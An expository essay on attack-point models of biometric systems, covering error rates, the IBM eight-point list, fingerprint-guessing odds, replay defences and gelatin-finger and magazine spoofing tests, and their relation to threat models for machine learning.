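# Attack-point models of biometric systems and their relation to threat models for machine learning

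## How a biometric system works and how its errors are counted

Biometric systems automatically recognise people from characteristics of their bodies and behaviour, such as their fingerprints, faces, irises, voices or the way they sign their names. *Biometrics 101* (Bolle, Connell and colleagues, 2002) places this method beside two older ways of proving identity, showing something one owns, such as a key or passport, and repeating something one knows, such as a password. An attack-point model lists the places where someone can interfere with a biometric system, usually with a diagram. Three researchers at IBM produced the best-known one in 2001, with eight numbered points. Researchers who study the security of machine learning (software that derives its rules from examples instead of taking them from a programmer) have since made their own models, parts of which look much like the IBM list.

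### From a finger to a decision

Suppose a laboratory uses fingerprints to control entry to a storeroom, and a new technician, Marta, needs to enrol. A supervisor checks her papers, and she puts a finger on the sensor, which records an image. Software separates the print from the background and checks the quality of the image; if it is too poor, she tries again. The next module, the feature extractor, reduces the image to the details used for comparison. For fingerprints these are usually minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits, each recorded with its position and direction. The result is a template, a compact record of perhaps a few hundred bytes, which the system stores under Marta's name in a template database. It often stores several templates, each from a separate press of the finger.

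Verification happens every time Marta wants to get in. She claims an identity, say by holding up a badge, and puts her finger on the sensor. The same steps produce a fresh set of features, and the matcher compares them with the templates under the claimed name. *Hill-Climbing and Brute-Force Attacks on Biometric Systems* (Martinez-Diaz, Fierrez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2006) describes the matcher in a fingerprint package from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This matcher lists pairs of minutiae within each print, with the distance and relative direction between them. It then finds pairs that agree, within a tolerance, across the two prints and joins them into clusters. Larger clusters give higher scores. Since only relative distances and directions count, it does little harm if Marta puts her finger down slightly turned.

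With several templates on file the matcher returns several scores, and a fusion rule combines them into one. Russu (2017), in *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, uses a simple rule for faces. Write $x$ for the features of the new sample and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the stored templates of the claimed identity $c$. The combined score is the mean of the single ones:

$$s_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(x, x_i), \qquad s(x, x_i) = e^{-\lVert x - x_i \rVert}$$

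A sample identical to a template scores 1 against it, and the score falls towards 0 as the distance grows. If a new sample lies at distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 from three templates, the individual scores are about 0.82, 0.61 and 0.41, and their mean is 0.61. Fusion rules can also combine different traits, such as a face and a fingerprint. Finally, the system compares the combined score with the decision threshold. This sample opens the door at a threshold of 0.60 but not at 0.65.

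Verification is a one-to-one comparison, because the system uses the claimed name to fetch the right templates. In identification nobody claims a name, so the system compares the sample with every template on file and ranks the scores to give an operator a list of the most likely candidates. ISO/IEC's international vocabulary for the field, *Information technology — Vocabulary — Part 37* (2022), uses "biometric recognition" for both. The consequences of an error depend on which is being done. A wrong match at Marta's door lets an intruder in, while a wrong match against a list of wanted people stops an innocent traveller, and the dangerous error there is a missed match. The trade publication Biometric Update reported in July 2026 that the meaning of "false acceptance" still depends on which claim the person is making.

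### Two error rates and one threshold

A typed password either matches the stored one or does not. Two images of the same finger never match exactly, because the skin dries out or gets cut and the light and angle change. Adler, in *Biometric System Security*, calls this variation the key design challenge for biometric algorithms. A matcher has to tolerate some difference, so it will sometimes accept the wrong person.

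Testers measure false accepts with zero-effort impostors, people who present their own unaltered trait under someone else's identity. The false accept rate (FAR) is the share of zero-effort impostor attempts that the system accepts. The false reject rate (FRR) is the share of genuine attempts that it rejects. Both rates depend on the threshold. In an invented example, ten attempts by Marta score 42, 55, 61, 66, 70, 74, 78, 83, 88 and 93 out of 100, and ten by colleagues who borrow her badge and use their own fingers score 8, 13, 17, 22, 26, 31, 37, 45, 52 and 64.

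| Threshold | Impostors accepted | FAR | Marta rejected | FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 50 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 55 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 60 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 70 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 4 of 10 | 40% |

Every row uses the same fingers and the same matcher, with a different threshold. Bolle and colleagues describe the choice of threshold as one between security and convenience. The two error rates are equal at a threshold of 55, where both are 10%. This value is called the equal error rate, and vendors and researchers like to quote it because it is a single number. Bolle and colleagues think it may not be that relevant, since the designer of a given installation fixes one of the two rates and accepts the other that results.

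Real tests work the same way with more fingers. Martinez-Diaz and colleagues took ten images of each of 150 fingers from 75 people. They used one image of each finger as the template and the other nine as genuine attempts, which gave 1,350 genuine scores. Comparing each template with one image of every other finger gave 22,350 impostor scores. At a threshold of 35, the NIST software had a FAR of 0.10% and an FRR of 3.33%, or about 22 wrong acceptances and 45 wrong rejections. A matcher small enough to run on a smart card did much worse on the same prints, with an FRR of 17.33% at a FAR of about 0.16%.

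Error rates also depend on whom the testers leave out. A system can refuse to enrol people whose fingers are hard to read, such as bricklayers with worn ridges. Bolle and colleagues warn that a tester can keep improving the other error rates by raising the "failure to enroll" rate.

### What one in a thousand means

If each random attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the average number of attempts up to the first success is $1/p$. A FAR of 0.1% means $p = 0.001$, so the average is 1,000 attempts, the figure Martinez-Diaz and colleagues give for the NIST software. The actual number varies widely. The chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is $1 - 0.999^N$, which is about 63% after 1,000 attempts and reaches 95% only after about 3,000. Identification is harder than verification because it compares a person with everyone enrolled. At this error rate, a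 stranger compared with 1,000 enrolled people has about a 63% chance of matching at least one of them.

Most systems limit retries. A presentation on fingerprint testing, *On security evaluation of fingerprint recognition systems*, groups attempts into transactions with a fixed number of tries, and each transaction has a new attacker or a new victim. If a transaction allows three independent tries, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false match, about 1,000 transactions give a 95% chance of getting in. The presentation compares this kind of attack to guessing a PIN. Three guesses at a random six-digit PIN have a three-in-a-million chance of success, compared with roughly three in a thousand for a fingerprint transaction. NIST's guidance for some time required a false match rate of one in a thousand; Biometric Update reported that the revised guidance asks for one in 10,000.

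These error calculations do not cover an attacker who prepares, because the FAR comes from comparisons between the ordinary traits of people who were not trying to get in. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), used to certify login devices, reproduces the official definition of these comparisons, with a note that they "do not accurately model operational system behaviour in the presence of impostors". Adler likewise treats the FAR as a measure of resistance only to zero-effort attackers. *Wolf Attack Probability* (2007) lists the zero-effort attack as one form of deliberate impersonation, alongside brute force and the use of an artefact such as a fake finger.

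The false accept rate is also an average over people. Adler recounts a classification of users in which "lambs" are easy to imitate and account for a significant share of all false accepts. An attacker who can tell which colleague is a lamb has a better chance of being accepted than the average of one in a thousand.

An attacker who simply guesses may need more or fewer attempts than the false acceptance rate suggests. Martinez-Diaz and colleagues point out that their 1,000 attempts require a collection of more than a thousand real fingerprint templates to send to the matcher, and that random synthetic templates would take longer. Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020), in *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, found that random inputs can succeed more often than other people's real samples against systems that train a classifier on samples from the user and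 from other people. One such system wrongly accepted other people 3% of the time on average but accepted up to 78% of vectors of random numbers, so an attacker would need fewer than two attempts on average.

Zhao and colleagues explain the gap with a toy case. Suppose a single feature runs from 0 to 1, all of the user's samples fall below 0.5 and everyone else's fall above it. A classifier that draws its line at 0.5 makes no errors on either group, so its false accept rate (FAR) and false reject rate (FRR) are both zero. It still accepts a random number half the time. Most of the region that the classifier accepts contains nobody's real trait, so a test with real traits never probes that part. In experiments on 16 combinations of trait and classifier, the share of random inputs accepted exceeded the equal error rate in nine. The systems were reconstructed from published designs, and the attacker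 was assumed to be able to bypass the camera or touchscreen and submit numbers directly. When the researchers added suitable noise to the training data as negative examples, the acceptance of random inputs fell below the FAR in 15 of the 16 cases. The FAR is still a poor guide to such an attack, since the same FAR went with very different acceptance of random inputs before and after the noise was added.

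An adversary who prepares the images can also greatly increase the false rejection rate. According to the survey *Biometrics* (2021), a leading face recogniser at a FAR of 0.1% accepted 99.82% of genuine attempts on a standard test set, but only 0.17% after an adversary altered the images with a purpose-built program.

### Stating who the attacker is

If an error rate holds only for one kind of attacker, anyone making a security claim has to say which kind they mean. A threat model describes that attacker. Russu bases his on adversarial machine learning, the study of learning systems under attack, and specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

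The goal may be to get in as somebody else, to keep rightful users out, or to extract private information such as a template, and the target may be one chosen person or anyone at all. Knowledge covers the type of sensor, the workings of the feature extractor and matcher, the threshold, and perhaps some of the templates. Analysts often assume perfect knowledge, which is unrealistic but gives an upper bound on the damage. Capability covers what the attacker can change and where they can reach: the sensor, the connections between modules, the modules themselves or the template database. All the points at which an attacker can strike make up the attack surface. Once these are fixed, Russu writes the best attack as the solution of

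$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; g(a; \theta)$$

where $g$ scores how well an action $a$ serves the goal, $\theta$ stands for what the attacker knows and $\mathcal{A}$ for the actions within reach.

Suppose an attacker wants to enter as Marta, has lifted one of her fingerprints from a glass, knows nothing else, and can reach only the sensor. Their best option is to make a fake finger as close to the lifted print as possible. A second attacker, the kind in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, has no print but can submit feature vectors directly and knows how many numbers each contains. A fake finger is no use to them. A list of attack points distinguishes these two attackers only by where they attack. Russu criticizes several earlier studies of biometric weaknesses for never making clear what the attacker had to know, and a numbered diagram of attack points can also leave this out.

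An attacker can target a learning system while its owners are building it or while they are using it. In Russu's example of a spam filter, a spammer who writes "che4p" for "cheap" attacks the finished filter. This is evasion, which means manipulating an input at the time of use so that the model decides wrongly. A spammer who slips misleading messages into the filter's training data is poisoning it, and can afterwards send ordinary spam. In biometrics, the nearest equivalent to the time of use is verification, and the nearest equivalent to training is enrolment, together with any later updating of templates. Adler describes an attack at enrolment without using the machine-learning terms. If someone enrols many noisy samples, some systems will automatically lower their threshold, which raises the FAR for everyone that the threshold covers.

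### Templates as training data

Enrolment is comparable to training because it stores data that the system uses in every later decision. Changing Marta's template changes the decisions about her, although the matcher's code stays the same. The examples from which a classifier learns have the same role. Russu makes the link explicit, saying that from a machine-learning perspective, an attacker who holds some of the templates, or other images of the same people, has some knowledge of the classifier's training data.

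How closely enrolment resembles training depends on the design. In the systems that Zhao and colleagues rebuilt, enrolment is training, because the software trains the user's classifier with the enrolment samples as positive examples. A fingerprint matcher of the NIST kind does no training at enrolment. It stores an example and measures distances to it, as the simplest learning methods also do. The standard term "biometric reference" covers the whole range, since it may mean a stored sample, a template or a model. The FIDO Alliance's text gives a statistical model of a speaker's voice as one example. Templates and training data still differ, because a false template usually harms one person, whereas bad training data can distort decisions about everybody. A modern face system also has training data of the usual sort besides its templates, because its feature extractor learned from images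 of other people long before the user enrolled.

Comparing the biometric attack points with the later taxonomies of attacks on machine learning raises two separate questions. The first is how closely they resemble each other, that is, whether the same places and kinds of interference appear in both. The second is whether the people who drew up the later taxonomies borrowed from the biometric list, which only documents can settle, through citations, shared authors or an explicit acknowledgment. Similar lists are weak evidence of borrowing, because two groups who each sketch a chain from sensor to features to model to decision will mark many of the same points even if they have never read each other's work. In Russu's thesis the borrowing is documented, and it went from machine learning to biometrics.

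## Eight numbered points of attack (1999–2002)

Two years before the IBM list appeared, cryptographer Bruce Schneier's short column *Biometrics: Uses and Abuses* (*Communications of the ACM*, August 1999) explained why a fingerprint makes a poor secret. Schneier distinguished forging a trait from stealing one. He thought forging was hard because few people can put a false fingerprint on a finger, though experiments with artificial fingers soon made that look optimistic. Stealing was often easy. He imagined a remote service that asks customers to mail in a Polaroid of themselves and compares it with a picture on file. An impostor could photograph Alice when she is not looking and mail in the result, and the service would correctly match the picture to Alice but admit the impostor.

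A fingerprint reader that sends its images over a network has the same weakness, because an attacker can insert a digital copy of Alice's thumbprint into the traffic. Schneier concluded that a biometric works only if the verifier can establish that the sample came from the person at the time of verification and that it matches the record on file. Having a copy of a print doesn't prove identity, since people leave prints on everything they touch. Theft of a biometric is also permanent. Alice can replace a leaked digital certificate, but she has only two thumbs. If the same thumbprint opens her car, her medical records and her email, a theft from any of these exposes the rest. Schneier still saw a use for biometrics where the link from reader to verifier is secure, as when a fingerprint unlocks a key stored on a card in the user's own computer.

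Nalini Ratha, Jonathan Connell and Ruud Bolle, at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center, were working on such links at the time. Ratha and Bolle wrote a chapter on smart-card authentication for a 1999 book, and in October of that year all three published a paper on a secure authentication system based on biometrics. A paper on hiding data inside compressed fingerprint images followed in November 2000. Storing the template on a smart card avoids a central database, but Bolle and colleagues later pointed out that whoever holds the card has ample time to tamper with it.

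The three researchers published their analysis of attacks several times in 2001. An early version appeared in an IBM research report of 2 March, *Secure User Authentication Using Automated Biometrics*. In June they presented a six-page conference paper, *An Analysis of Minutiae Matching Strength*, which outlined the security holes and calculated how hard it is to guess a fingerprint. The longest treatment, *Enhancing security and privacy in biometrics-based authentication systems*, appeared in the IBM Systems Journal later that year. They worried most about remote applications, such as online shopping, where nobody watches the person at the sensor. The conference paper cites Schneier's column, which shows his influence on the work.

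### From the sensor to the decision

Ratha, Connell and Bolle drew a biometric system as a chain from the sensor through the feature extractor and matcher to the decision, with stored templates feeding into the matcher. They numbered the components and the connections between them. A year later, Bolle and colleagues used an eleven-point version in which two of the original points have new numbers. The last column of the table gives the numbers from that version.

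| Point | Component or channel | What the attacker does | Number in 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensor | Presents a fake or imitated trait | 1 |
| 2 | Channel from sensor to feature extractor | Replays an old signal or sends an invented one | 2 |
| 3 | Feature extractor | Makes it output features of the attacker's choice | 3 |
| 4 | Channel from feature extractor to matcher | Substitutes other features | 4 |
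| 5 | Matcher | Makes it output scores of the attacker's choice | 5 |
| 6 | Stored templates | Alters, adds or removes templates | 10 |
| 7 | Channel from stored templates to matcher | Changes a template on its way | 7 |
| 8 | Final decision | Overrides it | 6 |

At point 1 the attacker presents a rubber finger, a photograph or a mask to the sensor, without changing anything inside the system. The IBM researchers suggested measuring something that a copy lacks, such as a pulse or the electrical conductivity of skin. Bolle and colleagues knew of scanners that rejected dead or fake fingers but thought the problem needed much more research. They recommended combining traits, because an impostor then has to copy more than one. This also changes the ordinary error rates. If two independent traits each have a FAR of 1% and an FRR of 3%, a system that requires both to match has a FAR of 0.01% and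 an FRR of about 5.9%. None of these measures helps if a thief forces Marta to put her own finger on the sensor at the storeroom door. Bolle and colleagues classed such coercion under point 1 as well, and called for ways to detect it without endangering the victim.

Point 2 lies behind the sensor. The attacker sends the system a stored image of Marta's print, perhaps recorded during one of her earlier visits, without placing a finger on the sensor. The matcher correctly gives the image a high score, because it is an image of Marta's finger. Guards offer limited protection here. Bolle and colleagues remark that a supervised installation such as an airport may resist brute force, which takes many attempts, and still fall to a replay. The IBM group's remedies for point 2, challenge-response and data hiding, come later in this section.

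The attack at point 3 uses a Trojan horse, a hostile program that passes for a legitimate one. It replaces the feature extractor and outputs a feature set the attacker chose in advance. Bolle and colleagues add that it may do so only at a given time or under a specific condition. A tester who never meets that condition would see the extractor work normally. As with other software, the defence is to keep untrusted code off the machine and check that the installed program is the right one.

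An attacker at point 4 replaces the feature extractor's output in transit to the matcher, which requires knowing the system's feature format. This is difficult where extractor and matcher form a single unit, but Bolle and colleagues call the threat "very real" if the system sends minutiae to a remote matcher, as it may when a smart card holds the template. The IBM researchers proposed encrypting the connection. Encryption keeps an outsider from reading or rewriting the features, but the channel also needs replay protection because encryption by itself does not stop an attacker from recording an encrypted message and sending it again.

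At point 5, the attacker replaces the matcher with a Trojan horse that outputs whatever score they choose, high to admit an intruder or low to reject a legitimate user.

Point 6 covers attacks on the stored templates. Suppose an intruder replaces Marta's template with one made from his own finger. He can then claim to be Marta at the door and press his own finger on the sensor, and the sensor, feature extractor and matcher will all work as designed. Marta can no longer get in. If the database is a list of wanted people, removing a person's template lets that person pass. At point 7 the attacker swaps the template on its way to the matcher, so a later inspection of the database would show no change.

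For points 5, 6 and 7, the IBM researchers suggested simply keeping the matcher and the database together in a secure place. They conceded that this does not help if an insider colludes with the attacker.

At point 8 the attacker changes the final result, however accurate the matcher is. If the system controls a door, for example, an attacker can open it by sending the lock a false "yes". Cryptography can protect the message so that the lock accepts only an authentic decision, but some people will still have permission to overrule the system. Bolle and colleagues explain that some operators need this power, for instance to deal with people who have no fingers, and that no safeguard within the system can wholly prevent them from abusing it.

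A password system shares many of these attack points, since it also has a channel that carries the password, a program that checks it, a stored file to check it against and a decision that an attacker could override. *Biometric perils and patches* (Ratha, Bolle and Connell, 2002) attributes the threats specific to biometrics mainly to the use of digital signals and the need for additional input devices. These threats correspond to points 1 and 2, where the attacker imitates or replays a trait. Bolle and colleagues also consider these two points the most dangerous, especially if the attack happens during enrolment.

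### The odds of a blind guess

An attacker who can send data to the matcher can guess minutiae without a copy of anybody's print. Ratha and colleagues calculated the odds that such a guess succeeds, to compare a fingerprint with a password. They assume an image of 300 by 300 pixels. A ridge and the valley beside it take up about 15 pixels, so the image divides into 20 by 20 cells, each with room for one minutia pointing in one of four directions. The attacker knows this format and places minutiae in cells at random, with random directions. The matcher accepts the guess if enough minutiae agree with the template in both cell and direction. The attacker doesn't learn how close a guess came.

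The simpler of the paper's two models treats a print as a single long password. According to lukenotricks (2009), in *On the Entropy of Fingerprints*, a security blogger's summary of the calculation, matching ten minutiae in four possible directions gives about $2^{85}$ possibilities, comparable to a random password of 13 printable characters. The count is

$$\binom{400}{10}\times 4^{10}$$

that is, the number of ways to choose ten cells out of 400, times four directions for each minutia.

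In practice a template holds more minutiae than the threshold requires, and the attacker can submit more too. The fuller model allows for this. Write $K$ for the number of cells, $d$ for the number of directions, $N$ for the number of minutiae in both the template and the guess, and $m$ for the number that must agree. In the notation of *Wolf Attack Probability*, slightly simplified, the chance $p$ that one guessed minutia hits a minutia of the template, and the chance $P$ that the whole guess succeeds, are

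$$p = \frac{N}{(K-N+1)\,d}, \qquad P = \sum_{t=m}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\,p^{t}(1-p)^{N-t}$$

With 40 minutiae on each side, $p$ is $40/(361 \times 4)$, or about 0.028. This is the attacker's chance on the last of the 40 guesses if every earlier guess missed, because 39 cells have been used, 361 remain, and all 40 of the template's minutiae are still there to hit. No other guess has a better chance. Ratha, Connell and Bolle used this value for all 40 guesses so that any error would be in the attacker's favour. The sum then adds the probabilities of getting $m$ hits, $m+1$ hits and so on up to 40.

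A random guess produces about 1.1 hits on average, far below the threshold of 25. *Wolf Attack Probability* reports the IBM result as a probability of about $2^{-80}$. At a billion guesses a second, $2^{80}$ guesses would take about 38 million years. However, the formula above gives about $2^{-95}$ with the stated values. The reason for the difference is unclear, and later writers repeat the $2^{-80}$ figure.

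Une and colleagues also worked out the probability exactly, by first asking how many cells coincide and then how many of the minutiae in those cells point the same way:

$$\sum_{j=m}^{N}\frac{\binom{N}{j}\binom{K-N}{N-j}}{\binom{K}{N}}\;\sum_{t=m}^{j}\binom{j}{t}\left(\frac{1}{d}\right)^{t}\left(1-\frac{1}{d}\right)^{j-t}$$

This comes to about $2^{-111}$. The IBM approximation gives a much larger chance because it assumes every guess can hit any of the 40 targets. Each hit actually removes a target, so an attacker with 24 hits has only 16 left. The published figure is therefore conservative within the model's assumptions.

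The estimate still depends heavily on its assumptions, including the threshold. If the matcher requires 10 agreements instead of 25, the approximate formula gives about one chance in ten million. A designer cannot simply insist on 25, because a higher threshold also raises the FRR. The estimate also assumes that minutiae are equally likely to fall anywhere and are independent of one another, which is not true of real fingers. lukenotricks cites a later survey that found matching 20 out of 36 minutiae at random to be at least as hard as guessing a six-character password of letters and digits, which has about $10^{11}$ possibilities, or $2^{36}$.

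The model also assumes that the attacker guesses a fixed number of minutiae. An attacker who instead fills all 400 cells is certain to get the positions right and needs luck only with the directions. Ratha, Connell and Bolle recognized this but argued that a system would easily detect and reject such an input. Une and colleagues objected that a measure of the matcher's strength should not depend on an extra safeguard. Their "wolf attack" with 400 minutiae succeeds with a probability of about $2^{-21}$ at the same threshold.

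Most importantly, $2^{-80}$ is the chance of success for an attacker who invents minutiae, and an attacker with a collection of real prints does far better. The NIST matcher described earlier accepted one wrong finger in a thousand, or about $2^{-10}$. That matcher uses a different kind of score, so the two figures do not measure the same thing, but 80 bits greatly overstates the strength of fingerprint recognition in general.

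### Proving that a signal is fresh

Replay at point 2 takes much less effort than guessing, and the IBM group proposed its own remedies for it. A stolen image is a genuine image of the right finger, so comparing it more carefully with the template does not help. The system has to check whether the sensor has just captured the image.

In a challenge-response protocol, the verifier sends an unpredictable question that only someone taking part at that moment can answer. In speaker recognition, for example, the system can ask the caller to say a phrase it has just made up, which a recording of an earlier call will not contain. Bolle and colleagues call this approach more intrusive, complex and expensive than an ordinary check, and they say speech software that learns to imitate a voice could defeat it. For fingerprints, they mention interactive systems that use video of the finger instead of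 a single image.

The IBM researchers also wanted the server to challenge the sensor directly, without involving the user. The sensor would need some computing power, which Bolle and colleagues thought feasible because many silicon fingerprint scanners could include a secure processor. Suppose the server requests the brightness of pixels 812, 4,077 and 60,310. The sensor reads those values from the image it has just captured and returns them with the image, and the server checks that they match. An attacker who replays an old image with its old answer fails because the server has requested different pixels.

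If the rule for computing the answer is public, as it is in this illustration, an attacker who controls the channel can apply it to a stolen image. The sensor therefore has to hold a secret, such as a key or the rule itself. The system must then protect the sensor's processor instead of the channel, and the processor is easier to guard.

Data hiding ties the answer more closely to the image. Fingerprint systems often compress images with wavelet scalar quantisation (WSQ), which turns the picture into numbers that describe the ridges at different scales and rounds them to save space. Software can then change some of the rounded numbers by one so that their last binary digits spell out a short message. This changes the ridge pattern only slightly. A receiver who knows where to look can read the message, while the file looks like an ordinary compressed fingerprint to everybody else.

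To use data hiding against replay, the server sends a new string for each transaction, the software at the other end hides it in the compressed image, and the server extracts it and compares it with the one it sent. An image from an earlier transaction contains an earlier string, so the server rejects it. As with the pixel values, secrecy is essential, because an attacker who learns where the message sits can hide the new string in a stolen image. For this reason the IBM group returned to the method in *A secure protocol for data hiding in compressed fingerprint images*, where Ratha, Figueroa-Villanueva and colleagues analyse the security holes in their scheme and close them with established techniques from computer security.

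Both remedies meet only half of Schneier's first condition, because they can show that the sample was captured at the time of verification but not that it came from the person. A genuine sensor with a fake finger on it will capture a new image, answer the challenge correctly and hide the right string. Point 1 therefore needs its own defence. Template theft does too, and the journal paper proposed "cancelable" biometrics for it, which deliberately distort the trait in a way that the system can change after a theft.

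### What the numbers leave out

The eight points classify attacks by where the attacker interferes and leave out what the attacker wants. Altering a template can admit an impostor, shut out its owner or help a wanted person evade a watchlist, and all three count as point 6. Stealing a template, which damages its owner's privacy without changing any decision, fits the scheme badly, and Bolle and colleagues cover it in a separate remark about the database. They treat the attacker's knowledge just as briefly, stating only that an attacker who substitutes features or alters templates is assumed to know the data format. For someone planning a defence, it matters a great deal whether one engineer knows that format or anyone can look it up.

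Bolle and colleagues filled the most visible gap, enrolment, in 2002, when they added three points: the enrolment process, the channel that connects it to the database, and the application that the biometric protects. They consider enrolment open to the same attacks as the first six points on their list. They also warn that a system is only as secure as its enrolment database. A hacker who colludes with the supervisor of an enrolment centre can enrol under an invented identity and have a valid template from then on. The report also covers two attacks outside its numbered points, both taken from an official security specification: slipping through the door behind a legitimate user, and hill climbing, in which the attacker keeps adjusting the data until the matcher accepts it.

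The IBM team did not include the training of the algorithm among its numbered points of attack, although Bolle and colleagues describe a biometric system as a generic pattern recognition system, meaning software that assigns inputs to classes, with stages for acquisition, representation and matching. In their account of the matcher in the 2002 report, they list the quality of the data used to optimise it among the factors that determine how accurately it can estimate a match. They treat poor training data as a cause of errors and do not discuss deliberate corruption of the data.

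The list also omits errors that occur without any tampering. In *Biometric perils and patches*, Ratha and colleagues call these "problems common to any pattern recognition system". Their examples come from the speaker-recognition scheme that includes Adler's easily imitated lambs. In this scheme, sheep are well-behaved users, goats cause most false rejections, and wolves are good at imitating others. The IBM group added chameleons, who are both wolves and lambs. Bolle and colleagues explain why such people should exist. If a matcher measures the same distance from template $a$ to template $b$ as from $b$ to $a$, then anyone who resembles many other people is also someone whom many people resemble, so the wolves and lambs are the same people.

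The report therefore distinguishes between passive and active false accepts. A passive false accept, the kind the FAR measures, occurs when an ordinary stranger happens to resemble a lamb. An active one occurs when a wolf deliberately tries to get in, and its rate can be much higher. The wolf may use only his own voice at an intact microphone, exploiting a weakness that was already in the matcher. Bolle and colleagues describe the whole classification as "still poorly understood".

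## Artificial fingers and the sensor (2000–2002)

Unlike a wolf, who relies on a chance resemblance, an attacker can copy Marta's fingerprint. In September 2000 Ton van der Putte and Jeroen Keuning argued at CARDIS, a smart card conference, that making a good copy was feasible. According to a summary that the computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman posted to a cryptography mailing list, a skilled person with the right equipment, such as a dental technician, can copy a print that someone has left behind, and all current devices will accept the copy. The claim about "all current devices" goes further than a test of particular products can show. The summary gives no success rate, and the attack it describes requires a craftsman.

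### Gelatin on eleven fingerprint readers

Two years later, Tsutomu Matsumoto, a security researcher at Yokohama National University, showed that making a working artificial finger did not require a dental technician. He tested fingers made of gelatin, the setting agent in gummy sweets, on eleven commercial fingerprint systems. *Impact of Artificial "Gummy" Fingers on Fingerprint Systems* (Matsumoto et al., 2002) reported that all eleven accepted the gelatin fingers at "extremely high rates".

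This is hard to blame on one bad product because the devices varied. Matsumoto (2002), in *Importance of Open Discussion on Adversarial Analyses for Mobile Security Technologies*, lists seven optical sensors, which read ridges and valleys from reflected light, and four capacitive ones, which read them from differences in electrical capacitance. Nine systems compared minutiae and two compared the overall pattern. Silicone rubber, the older material for fakes, often fooled optical sensors but usually failed on capacitive ones. Gelatin worked on both, probably because it holds water. Matsumoto measured 16% moisture and a resistance of 16 megohms per centimetre in a live finger, against 23% and 20 megohms in a gelatin one. Silicone gave no reading for either. The IBM group had suggested electrical conductivity as something a copy lacks, but gelatin's conductivity was close to a live finger's.

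Either a live or a gelatin finger could be used at enrolment and again at verification, which gave four kinds of trial. The team made 100 one-to-one verification attempts in each kind and counted the acceptances. At a FAR of one in a thousand, an impostor using his own finger would expect one acceptance in every ten such series. Trials with a live finger at both stages gave the baseline. Presenting a gelatin finger against a live enrolment was the obvious case of identity theft.

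The two trials with a gelatin finger at enrolment are relevant to a different fraud. Suppose Marta enrols a gelatin copy of a friend's finger under her own name. If the system accepts both the copy and the real finger, she and the friend can each get in, and the log will record both as Marta. She could also enrol her own finger and hand out copies of it. Nobody steals anything from her in either case, so a defence built around protecting the owner's print would not prevent this fraud.

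The attacks also differ in how the attacker obtains the print. In the main experiment, five people in their twenties to forties let the researchers take impressions directly from their fingers. In another, the researchers copied a print left on a surface, which takes more equipment and skill but doesn't require the owner's consent. Copies from both sources fooled the devices, and the copy of the leftover print was detailed enough for sweat pores to show in the captured image. The evidence for leftover prints is weaker, though, because it comes from one person, and people differ a good deal in how clear a print their fingers leave.

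Later that year, Matsumoto's *Gummy and Conductive Silicone Rubber Fingers* reported on another material, silicone with an electrically conductive filler. The same devices accepted it at similarly high rates, except for two optical ones that seemed to check colour. Both had accepted gelatin.

### Faces, irises and a magazine's test bench

In May 2002, three days after Matsumoto presented his slides in Seoul, the German computer magazine *c't* published its own test, by Lisa Thalheim, Jan Krissler and Peter-Michael Ziegler. eWeek's *Body Check* (2002) is an English version. The testers tried to get past eleven products from that year's CeBIT trade fair with things an ordinary intruder could obtain.

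They sorted attacks into three kinds: deceiving the sensor, replaying recorded data behind it, and tampering with the stored reference data. These correspond to points 1, 2 and 6 of the IBM list, but the article does not cite it, and the three kinds are obvious enough that they might have arrived at them independently. Nearly all their tests targeted the sensor.

| Product | Type | What happened |
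|---|---|---|
| Siemens, Eutron and Veridicom readers, one Cherry keyboard | Capacitive fingerprint | Accepted traces left on the sensor by the last user |
| Identix reader, another Cherry keyboard | Optical fingerprint | Ignored such traces but accepted silicone copies |
| IdentAlink reader | Thermal fingerprint | Resisted traces and lifted prints; accepted silicone copies after some practice |
| Two Biocentric Solutions readers for handheld computers | Capacitive fingerprint | Too unreliable to test |
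| Cognitec FaceVACS-Logon | Face, by webcam | Accepted photographs on a laptop screen |
| Panasonic Authenticam | Iris | Rejected images on screens; accepted a high-resolution print with a living pupil behind it |

The capacitive result is the strangest because the attacker brings no copy of the fingerprint. The previous user's skin grease leaves the pattern on the sensor, and on the Siemens mouse, breathing on the sensor was sometimes enough to make it read that pattern again.

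The face test shows that the method of attack depends on what the attacker already has. The testers first deceived the camera with images from the program's own log files, which it stored without encryption, so weak storage made the attack on the camera possible. Then they assumed an attacker with no such access and secretly took three digital photographs of a registered user, two of which were enough. Face logins improved slowly after this. According to Hadid (2014), a team from Hanoi showed in 2009 how to get past the face logins supplied with Lenovo, Asus and Toshiba laptops.

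The magazine's evidence is weaker than Matsumoto's in several ways. It gives few counts and otherwise uses phrases such as "almost one hundred percent". The testers made the silicone copies from fingers pressed into wax with the owner's help, and they admit that a usable picture of a stranger's iris would be hard to get. They conclude that they outwitted every system tested, but nine products would be a fairer figure, because the two Biocentric readers sometimes needed 30 attempts to recognise their registered user and at other times let in an unregistered one. For replay attacks, the testers reconstructed a fingerprint image from data recorded on the cable of the Siemens mouse and explained how a device could play it back, but they did not report building one.

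Manufacturers objected that none of these products was meant for high security. Kuhn (2002), who summarised the article for a British mailing list, stressed the word "unsupervised". That condition limits the result, because a guard would notice someone holding a laptop up to a camera, though a thin copy on a fingertip is much easier to miss.

### Why a low false accept rate gave no protection

The *c't* testers complained that published studies relied almost entirely on the FAR and FRR. They pointed out that an intruder is unlikely to gather a thousand volunteers in the hope that the system mistakes one of them for the owner. Matsumoto listed six things an attacker might present, including the registered finger under duress, a severed fingertip, an artificial clone, and the attacker's own unaltered finger, which is the only case the FAR covers.

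In symbols, with $s$ for the matcher's score and $\tau$ for the decision threshold, the two rates in question are

$$\text{FAR} = P(s \ge \tau \mid \text{another person's own finger}), \qquad P(s \ge \tau \mid \text{a copy of the owner's finger})$$

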